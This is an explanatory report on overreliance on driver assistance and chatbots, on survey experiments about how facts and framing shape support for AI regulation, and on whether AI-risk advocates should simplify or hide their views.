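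Misplaced trust in AI does damage when it leads users to skip checks worth making. Checking an answer is worthwhile when the chance of an error is greater than *c*/*L*, where *c* is the time or money spent on checking and *L* is the time or money lost to an undetected error. If a lawyer needs five minutes to check a citation and a false one would lose her five hours, the threshold is one in 60, or about 1.7%. If she believes that her chatbot gets 1% of citations wrong, she won't check. If the true figure is 5%, that is overreliance, because each unchecked citation loses her 15 minutes on average, three times as long as checking would have taken. If the true figure is 0.5%, she is right not to check.

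To protect herself, she needs to know how often the AI makes mistakes on her own task. She could know this while believing that the AI looks up answers in a database, or misjudge the error rate despite understanding word prediction perfectly. The Searchlight poll is therefore weak evidence of danger. Driver assistance provides better evidence, because researchers have measured beliefs about particular uses, watched drivers and investigated the crashes.

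### What the name "Autopilot" did to drivers' beliefs

Most partially automated cars combine adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance from the vehicle ahead, with lane centring, which steers to keep the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, and Tesla sold its version as Autopilot.

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about five such systems. Each driver heard two of the five names, picked at random, and said which activities would be safe while each system was on (Teoh 2020, *What's in a name?*). *Driving Automation Research Program* (Teoh 2019) gives the percentages who considered each activity safe.

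| | Autopilot | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Driving Assistant Plus | Traffic Jam Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking hands off the wheel | 48% | 27% | 33% | 27% | 21% |
| Looking at scenery | 36% | 29% | 32% | 31% | 25% |
| Texting | 16% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Taking a nap | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Because the names were assigned at random, the differences between columns must come from the names, apart from sampling error. The name alone made drivers more willing to call texting safe. This is the clearest causal result about Autopilot, but it concerns only what people say. Few of the respondents had driven a car with such a system, and owners learn about their cars from many things besides the name.

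The survey also found that many respondents underestimated one system. Cadillac designed Super Cruise to let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, but only 27% thought this was safe.

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) found a different pattern among owners. It surveyed about 600 regular users, some 200 for each of three systems, and 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. If the name were the main cause, Autopilot should have had the highest share. IIHS suggested that design and marketing both contributed, and noted that Cadillac's television advertisements for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. A survey like this cannot separate the effects of name, design and marketing from one another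 or from differences among the owners. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and men outnumbered women in both groups.

Drivers also lose focus when a system has a modest name, because they get used to it working well on most days. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a month-long study in which people using Volvo's Pilot Assist were much more likely to check their phones or eat than when they drove unassisted. Some learned to do this while still satisfying the car's reminders to pay attention. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the researcher Ian Reagan suggested that some drivers were "getting lulled into a false sense of security over time".

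### The crashes

The crash investigations link deaths to overreliance, but not always to false beliefs. In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that he didn't react because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too heavily on Autopilot. But Huang had told his family that the car had veered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, so he relied on the system despite knowing about the fault.

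The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in its main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. It blamed a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do, and it thought the name might contribute. Even so, the remedy it had obtained was mostly a change to the cars. Jacobs reports in *California threatens to halt Tesla sales over Autopilot marketing* that Tesla recalled nearly two million vehicles in 2023 because its system did too little to prevent misuse, and that NHTSA was still examining at the end of 2025 whether the software update had worked.

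These files leave out the drivers who treated Autopilot as self-driving and never crashed, so they cannot show how much the belief adds to the risk. Insurance claims might have helped, but Teoh warned that Tesla had released Autopilot together with other safety features, so nobody could isolate its effect in the claims data.

Lawsuits deal more directly with what a driver believed. Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died when his Model S hit a fire truck at 70 mph on a Californian motorway, about 12 minutes after he had switched on Autopilot. According to *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Crash Into Fire Truck*, the suit alleged that he believed the car "would drive itself", and relied on remarks that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had made in 2016. Tesla answered that he had ignored the manual, repeated warnings in the car and a row of flashing emergency lights. The judge let the case go forward,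 but Tesla settled, so no jury decided what he had believed or why. In another case, in August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and awarded $243 million. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped, which could also happen in a car without Autopilot.

### The California ruling

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles filed accusations against Tesla over its marketing. From May 2021, Tesla's website had advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and promised trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. She wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with Full Self-Driving Capability could travel safely without a driver's constant attention. *California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags "autopilot"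 as misleading* quotes her calling this belief wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter".

According to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot". Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California and would keep its licences.

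A few days earlier, Tesla had asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order. *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) quotes a filing in which the company called the order "deeply flawed". Tesla wants the right to use both names again. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), the DMV maintained that the marketing led to dangerous over-reliance, and Tesla replied that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous".

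In a 2022 IIHS survey, 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving even though they had seen such warnings, which weakens Tesla's reply.

In California, the truth of a public claim decided an outcome because state law forbids misleading advertising and let the DMV threaten a penalty. The ruling changed what a company may tell buyers, but nobody has yet shown that it changed how buyers drive or how often they crash. Buyers who sued Tesla over its self-driving claims could not even prove that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court ruled that they could not proceed as a group for that reason. They have asked the full court to reconsider.

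### Overreliance on chatbots

In chatbot studies, researchers deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it, which would be unethical with drivers on a motorway.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong and let some of them consult a chatbot. When the researchers set the chatbot to answer correctly, participants scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without one. When they set it to answer wrongly, participants scored about 15 points lower. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback improved results, but scores still depended on whether the chatbot was right. Because the researchers controlled the chatbot's answers, the bad advice almost certainly caused the mistakes.

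In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to real accidents than puzzles are. They ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Every doctor had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial was small and did not involve real patients, and real systems do not err in half of all cases. Still, the training did not fully protect these informed users from the errors.

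### Whether warnings and explanations help

Explaining a chatbot's answers doesn't necessarily stop people from over-relying on them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested 308 participants and found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. A fluent justification seems to persuade people whether or not it is sound. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, because both gave them something to check.

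Expressions of doubt by an AI can also reduce users' mistakes somewhat. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), another experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a first-person admission of uncertainty, participants agreed with them less and were right more often. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

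A blunter warning can make people reject good advice as well as bad. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo and colleagues (2025) had 400 people answer questions by themselves, see a language model's advice and then answer again. They compared three remedies, including a disclaimer and highlighting of the parts where the model was uncertain. The remedies reduced overreliance, but people also turned down correct advice and generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. In Lee and See's terms, their trust fell without becoming better calibrated. The experiment suggests that the benefit of a true and simple public message like "AI makes mistakes" depends on how often the system is wrong. If the system is nearly always right, the message could leave people worse off.

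Training drivers has had similarly mixed results. Besides the study on names, IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reported one in which people tried to read a car's display. According to Teoh, training helped them notice when lane centring had stopped working and understand why. Participants were poor at recognising when the cruise control had failed to detect the vehicle ahead, the more dangerous failure to miss.

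Changing a car's design may do more than correcting what drivers believe about it. In the 2022 survey, most drivers who had received attention reminders said the reminders made them feel safer. Most respondents also accepted a lockout, which disables the system after repeated inattention, once they heard what it was for. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes cars that let the driver nudge the steering without switching the automation off. Most owners believe their own car works this way, whether or not it does. But owners whose cars do allow it were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The two groups had chosen different cars and were reporting intentions, so the design may not explain all of the difference. A better understanding of the system is unlikely to explain it, since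 most of the other owners also believed their cars allowed manual steering.

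## What experiments show about information, framing and support for AI policy

When voters learn something true about AI, it affects safety only if they then want a different policy and care about it enough for politicians to notice. Researchers test the first of these conditions with survey experiments, in which they show a fact or message to randomly chosen respondents and ask all respondents the same questions about policy.

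### Whether correcting a belief changes what people want

Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, combined survey analysis with randomised experiments. He found that specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the US federal budget went on foreign aid, significantly influenced Americans' political judgments. Many people who did not know these facts would have held different views if they had. The effect was largest among those who already knew most about politics, probably because they could more easily see what a new fact implied.

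Later experiments were less encouraging. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information About Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) gave people the true figure, which improved their estimates but hardly changed their attitudes to immigration. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan and colleagues (2019) corrected claims about crime and unemployment that Donald Trump had made in the 2016 campaign. Even his supporters became better informed, but they liked him about as much as before. *Barbarians at the Gate & Neighbors Next Door* describes a similar experiment on undocumented immigration. Facts produced no overall change in people's policy preferences in the short run, but they did change the reasons people gave for those preferences.

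These results are compatible if a fact changes a preference only when the preference depends on that fact. Someone who wants to cut foreign aid because she thinks it takes up a large part of the budget has a reason to reconsider when she learns that it doesn't. But learning that there are fewer immigrants than she thought gives her much less reason to reconsider her opposition to immigration if she opposes it because she worries about wages or national culture. Party loyalty also makes facts less likely to change preferences, as it probably did with Trump's supporters.

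Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, which might make it a more promising subject for corrections. But the best-known experiment of this kind found little effect. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults for their article *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*. They told three groups that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date (UC Merced, 2025). According to the abstract in National Affairs' *real work*, shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or spending on retraining. ScienceBlog reports that people came to expect automation a little sooner, and that the most distant date, 2060, produced more worry about job loss.

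The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. By a standard calculation, comparing two groups of that size on a yes-or-no question gives researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points. The experiment would probably not have detected a three-point shift in support, which can matter in a close vote. The treatments were also forecasts rather than facts, so respondents who found 2026 hard to believe could reject it.

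UC Merced, Menon's own university, oversimplified the result in a news article headlined *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. People can be worried even if a forecast doesn't add to their worry, and the article itself describes respondents as slightly more anxious after reading the shorter timelines. Still, the main result fits earlier research. *AI labor politics* summarises studies in which the spread of robots increased support for the far right and economic nationalism, but neither robots nor AI provoked a political revolt against the machines themselves.

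Reading about AI risk did not change experts' minds much either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts before and after they read material on AI safety. The experts generally liked what they read, especially an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Afterwards they were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the shift was too small to rule out chance.

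A public event at Harvard had a much larger effect. The audience heard a talk about existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, followed by a two-sided conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of this risk, if developers proceed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject changed their views less, as would be expected if the others were learning something new. But the audience had chosen to attend, and many were already worried. The before-and-after survey also cannot distinguish persuasion from a wish to agree with the speaker. Since nobody knows the true probability, the audience's estimates could have become more accurate or less.

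Correcting people's beliefs may not change their behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who received information about the accuracy of an AI's recommendations formed better-calibrated beliefs about that accuracy. But in the aggregate, they adjusted their own judgments to the recommendations in much the same way as the other participants.

### Which beliefs go with support for regulation

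Ordinary surveys can identify the beliefs that accompany support for AI regulation, but they cannot establish what causes that support. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI, although only 23% had heard of the EU's plans.

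Cremaschi and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in support was explained by the answers to each of the other questions. They used *S* = Var(E[*Y*|*X*])/Var(*Y*), where *Y* is support for legal requirements and *X* is the answer to another question. The numerator measures how much average support differs between people who gave different answers to *X*. For awareness of the EU rules, *S* would be zero if people who had heard of the rules supported legal requirements exactly as often as those who had not. Awareness explained almost none of the variation in support (0.3%), while people's opinion of whether the rules were adequate explained 32.9%.

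The ranking is more trustworthy than the published percentages. Support was 93% among people who thought the rules were not strict enough and 73% among those who thought them too strict. Putting the paper's response rates into its formula gives about 4.5% for the strictness question instead of the published 32.9%, so the published percentages are probably shares of something smaller than the total variation. Awareness ranks far lower by either calculation. Nine in ten people were already in favour, so there was little variation in support for knowledge of the law to explain.

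Fear of AI mattered more, though indirectly. Among people who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU rules were too lax, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.

Knowing about AI may matter more for policy support than knowing about a law. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. People who knew more about AI or thought it riskier were more supportive of regulation. Political ideology and trust in government made no significant difference. Perceived risk also predicted support in a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, reported in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). But in that survey, people who trusted government more were more willing to slow down or ban advanced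 AI, and people who trusted AI companies were less willing.

The two surveys may differ on trust because they asked different questions. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", which even someone who distrusts the state can accept, whereas a ban requires a government to use considerable power. Neither survey shows that teaching people about AI would increase support for regulation, since people who worry about AI may read more about it.

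### How a frame works

Political scientists call it emphasis framing when a speaker stresses one aspect of an issue. It differs from equivalency framing, in which the speaker gives the same information in different words, such as a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death.

In *Framing Theory* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe an attitude as a weighted sum, *A* = Σ*vᵢwᵢ*. Each *v* is a person's rating of something on one consideration, and each *w* is the weight she gives that consideration. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a voter rates a law requiring safety tests for AI +4 for preventing accidents and −2 for its cost to business. If she gives the two equal weight, her attitude is +1. An advertisement about accidents that shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 raises it to +2.8, and one about costs that shifts them to 0.2 and 0.8 lowers it to −0.8,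 though neither gives her any false or new information.

A correction changes a rating, not a weight. If she learns that the tests are cheaper than she thought and her rating for cost improves from −2 to −1, her attitude rises by 0.5 when the weights are equal, but by only 0.2 when cost has a weight of 0.2. If cost had no weight, the correction would have no effect. This may be why learning the true number of immigrants changed so few opinions about immigration. An exaggeration also changes ratings, for as long as the listener believes it. Framing changes the weights, so a campaigner can choose a frame without exaggerating anything.

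Most framing experiments show each participant a single frame, but in politics opponents respond with frames of their own. Chong and Druckman tested combinations of frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) and found that a frame's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. Opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel each other out. In the example, seeing both advertisements would leave the voter at +1, where she started. A message about AI that works well on its own could achieve little once companies advertise against it.

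They used "strength" to mean how persuasive people find a frame, and warned that a strong frame need not be a sound argument. Persuasiveness also depends on the audience. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024) in which a frame about AI replacing workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Like Gilens's result, this suggests that knowledge can make people more responsive to a political message.

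### Catastrophic and concrete messages

Advocates for AI safety have to choose between warning about extinction and warning about harms closer to everyday life. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to judge 18 messages, three on each of six themes (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This method, maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would let them rate every message highly.

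Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and people more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among respondents aged 18 to 24. Mental health had a low average largely because of one message, in which an AI therapist made the speaker doubt what was real.

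Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score for existential risk to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of anything in their own lives to compare it with. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death on a large scale but scored higher, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. Their higher score fits the third, because people know what a bomb does. But the experiment did not test any of these explanations.

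It also did not measure whether a message changed anyone's mind. Maximum difference scaling only ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if it is persuasive. A message about extinction could raise support for safety tests by five points and still rank below a message about jobs that didn't raise it at all, because people found the jobs message more compelling but already agreed with it. Trippenbach and colleagues also had a stake in the answer, since they wrote the paper to find ways to mobilise the public on AI risk.

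In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the danger to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Framing researchers distinguish episodic frames, which tell one person's story, from thematic frames, which describe a wider pattern. *The As-If Machine* (2026) presents an AI tool that writes personalised stories about how a policy could affect the reader, and reports a similar problem with stories about cuts to science funding. The stories made the consequences more concrete, but in one study, 13% of the comments about ways the tool had failed came from people who had thought about a personal predicament and not about funding as a policy. Concrete stories may need to mention the law that could have changed what happened to the person.

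Concrete messages can also mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues point to public interest in the suicide of Adam Raine, whose death led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. They acknowledge that vivid cases lead people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, but still recommend these stories for raising the salience of AI, even when the harm is rare. People can therefore come away from an accurate story with a wrong impression of how often such deaths happen. Advocates could avoid this by including the best available estimate, but Trippenbach and colleagues did not test whether doing so would make the story less appealing.

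None of these experiments compared an accurate message with an exaggerated version of it, which is the comparison most relevant to the dispute about accuracy. Menon and Zhang came closest. They varied the predicted date of job losses from AI, and the most dramatic date did not produce the most support for action. But nobody knew in 2024 which date was right, so their experiment does not settle the matter. A proper test would use a claim with a known answer, such as a published accident rate. One group would read the true figure and another an inflated one. Researchers would ask about policy straight away, reveal the true figure to everyone, and weeks later ask about policy again and about trust in the sender. That would show whether exaggeration wins any support, and how much of that support remains after people learn the true figure.

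### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics often object that warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants. The experiments took place in 2024, with 3,000 participants from the US in February, 1,500 each from the US and the UK in May, and 4,800 from the US in June. Some participants saw five news headlines with opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

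The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would look significant by chance, so they adjusted their significance levels.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
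| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 (not significant after adjustment) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 (not significant after adjustment) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 (just short of significance after adjustment) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Extinction stories do not seem to have crowded out other concerns. Crowding out should produce negative numbers in the last three rows, but only one row has a negative number, and that result did not reappear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised belief in AI's capacity for immediate harm, perhaps because people who have just read that AI could escape control are more willing to believe other bad things about it. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential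 ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The headlines about extinction made people take that risk more seriously, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. So a theme that ranks last for appeal can still change beliefs. In earlier rounds, Hoes and Gilardi also asked about petitions and support for AI policies, but their main results concern what people believed AI would do.

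Speculative stories may draw attention to harms that people would otherwise overlook. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types and calculated the Shannon entropy of the answers, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types. It was 2.33 bits in the control group, 2.93 among people who only read stories and 3.70 among people who also discussed them, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types. The control group mostly named damage to health, loss of services and invasion of privacy, while political and civic harms came up only in the discussions. These stories were about healthcare, though, and a story about extinction might not broaden people's thinking in the same way.

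The critics' argument is partly about institutions, and experiments on individuals cannot test that part. A person can worry about bias and extinction at the same time, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on one has a day less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention remain an open question.

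Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms by making AI seem powerful, which attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains that they would have to show both that the talk caused the investment and that the investment reduced attention to present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT attracted it and the resulting boom increased fears of extinction. Researchers can't randomly assign extinction warnings to parliaments, so the evidence would have to come from records of what committees discussed and what funders paid for.

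### From a survey answer to a law

Most of these experiments showed people a message once and asked their opinions soon afterwards. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman studied competing messages separated by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of earlier ones had faded, though those who had thought carefully about the issue kept their first opinion longer. An advocate would probably have to repeat a message about AI for months to keep any support it won, and the experiments on AI don't show whether repetition would work.

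Making AI regulation a priority may be harder than winning support for it. Nine in ten Germans already wanted legal requirements for AI in 2023. But in a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues reported on in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They argue that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public gives such low priority. An experiment that measures only support for regulation can therefore miss a message's effect on how much people care about the issue, which may be what an advocate most needs to change. Trippenbach and colleagues have some evidence on public attention from internet searches. Despite years of prominent warnings about extinction, searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories about suicides linked to chatbots appeared in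 August 2025.

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey shows how far law can diverge from public opinion. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations whose aims and enforcers varied at random. They picked proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. US respondents shared this preference and also favoured government regulation over self-regulation by companies. Yet Lundgren and Tallberg describe US policy as led by innovation and the market, which makes it the least consistent with public preferences of the approaches they compared. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs cared less about putting safety first, which could explain part of the gap if politicians listen more to such people.

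Officials can change their minds quickly, perhaps in response to events. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Hatz and colleagues cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the increase, because much else happened that year, including extensive news coverage. Greater knowledge is unlikely to fully explain it either, since 52% of the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

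## Whether advocates should simplify, soften or say everything they believe

None of the experiments on AI messages compared a candid warning with a softened one, so people who warn about AI have had to rely mostly on argument to choose between them. Climate scientists had much the same dispute decades earlier. One of them, Stephen Schneider, gave its best-known statement in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine.

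Schneider said that scientists have an ethical duty to tell the whole truth, with all their doubts and caveats. But he said they are also human beings who want a better world, which in his field meant reducing the risk of disastrous climate change. To do that they need broad support, which takes a great deal of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and make little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula can solve. He said each scientist has to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

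Schneider's opponents usually quoted the part about scary scenarios and left out the last sentence. In March 1996 Julian Simon, an economist who thought environmentalists' warnings were wrong, went further. He wrote in the newspaper of the American Physical Society that Schneider had said scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this. Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print, but Schneider complained that even the corrected quotation was out of context.

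Schneider replied that he had been attacking a media system that forces scientists to speak in sound bites. He suggested that scientists look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. He also asked them to separate the scientific questions of what could happen and how likely it is from the question of what to do about it, which depends on values.

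Schneider's critics misquoted him, but even in the full passage he says that scientists have to play down their doubts to get coverage. He hopes they can be both honest and effective, but hoping for both doesn't show how to do it. A good metaphor helps, because someone who compares a safety law to fire insurance is also telling her listeners that the disaster may never happen. Longer writings, like METR's later note on its time horizons, help only the people who look them up.

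### The case for a very short message

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, argued in *You Get About Five Words* that the larger a group is, the less its members can all know. Two people who talk for three hours every working day can exchange about 4.3 million words in a year and clear up confusion as it arises. Ten people have to rely on books or monologues that may not address what confuses each of them. A hundred people won't all read the same books, so they can share perhaps several blog posts' worth of ideas, and a thousand people can share one post. In *You have four words*, another version of the post, he concluded that anyone who wants to coordinate thousands of people has "about five words".

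Arnold warned that he had made the numbers up, and later admitted that he had not really argued for the figure of five. A critic of the post, which Arnold eventually renamed *You Have About Five Words*, objected that everyone vaguely knows that large audiences absorb less, and that a made-up number could leave readers with a worse understanding than before. Arnold wanted growing movements to be more careful about which few words they spread, and did not mean to recommend slogans. He was thinking of "EA is talent constrained", a slogan in the effective altruism (EA) movement, which many readers took to mean that its organisations needed any reasonably talented person.

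The argument holds only if the people in the audience have to act together and nobody can supply the detail later. That is roughly true of voters or people signing a petition. But millions of people follow tax codes thousands of pages long, because each of them needs only a few of the rules and can ask an accountant. The argument is also weaker for legislatures than for the public. The House of Commons has 650 members, and by Arnold's own scale a group that size could share about a blog post's worth of detail. Members also have staff who can read more.

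Public alarm may not last long, which gives short messages another advantage. An advocate who needs a month to explain herself may miss a moment like August 2025, when stories about chatbots and suicide drew attention to AI regulation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide, plans for such moments. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) distinguishes "wave" content, such as social media posts that follow the news, from "rock" content, such as books that stay useful for years. Someone might hear of the danger on a talk show, look up the book and then subscribe to a newsletter. This resembles Schneider's second remedy and also depends on people looking further. MIRI acknowledged it was hard to measure how well any of its channels worked.

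### Shortening a message and hiding a view

Advocates use the word "tactical" both for shortening a message and for hiding their views, but length has little to do with concealment. "Nobody should build superintelligence yet" states the speaker's position openly in five words. An advocate who mainly fears that AI will escape human control hides that view by writing a fifty-page report on AI and bioweapons that never mentions it.

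In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who worked together at the AI company Conjecture, attacked advocates for hiding their views. They described a line of reasoning they had often heard from people in AI safety. On this reasoning, stopping progress towards AGI would be great but is infeasible, so it is better to advocate something feasible. Voicing extreme opinions would make officials take the feasible proposal less seriously, because those opinions lie outside the "Overton window", the range of views that people regard as respectable. An advocate who reasons this way says nothing false but keeps her real opinion to herself.

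Leahy and Alfour argue that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false, whatever the intention. They also think it is bad strategy. Their example is the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Many safety researchers endorsed such policies loudly and said little or nothing in public about wanting a halt. When Leahy and Alfour then called for one, people told them that most of the field disagreed. They think the Overton window consists largely of what respected people are willing to say, so respected people who wait for it to shift before speaking keep it from shifting.

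They also argue that someone who calculates that honesty would increase the danger should be honest anyway, because concealment has more unintended consequences than she expects, and because subordinates and outsiders copy what leaders do. They wanted prominent organisations and company leaders who privately put the chance that everyone would die above 10% to say so publicly and then plan together.

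One expert's silence could keep many others silent. Suppose 100 experts privately favour a halt but differ in how many others must say so before they will. The first will speak alone, the second once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all 100 end up speaking. But if the second keeps quiet for tactical reasons, the third never sees two others speak, so she stays quiet too, as does everyone after her. The public then hears from only one expert, who seems eccentric even though the other 99 agree with him.

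This works only if the experts do agree, and several people who replied to the post denied that they do. One put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 35% but thought well-designed scaling policies could reduce it to below 5% if a regulator made them compulsory. Paul Christiano, a researcher whom Leahy and Alfour had accused of the "loudest silence", replied that he often said slower development would be safer and usually added that it would be costly and politically difficult. Seth Herd thought most serious people in the field honestly believe that AI development should stop, that nobody can stop it, and that a failed attempt might make extinction more likely. He added that public speakers don't get many words, and questioned whether saying that development should stop was the best use of them.

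Another critic said he would gladly press a magic button that stopped progress towards AGI for 50 years, but argued that if everyone who shared that wish said so, listeners might conclude that the whole field supported the actual proposals for a pause, which many of its members thought were bad policy. A further objection was that, with climate change, it helped when scientists said publicly that the risk was real, but pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy did harm. An advocate can heed this objection without hiding anything, by stating her estimate of the risk plainly and admitting that she doesn't know which policy would reduce it.

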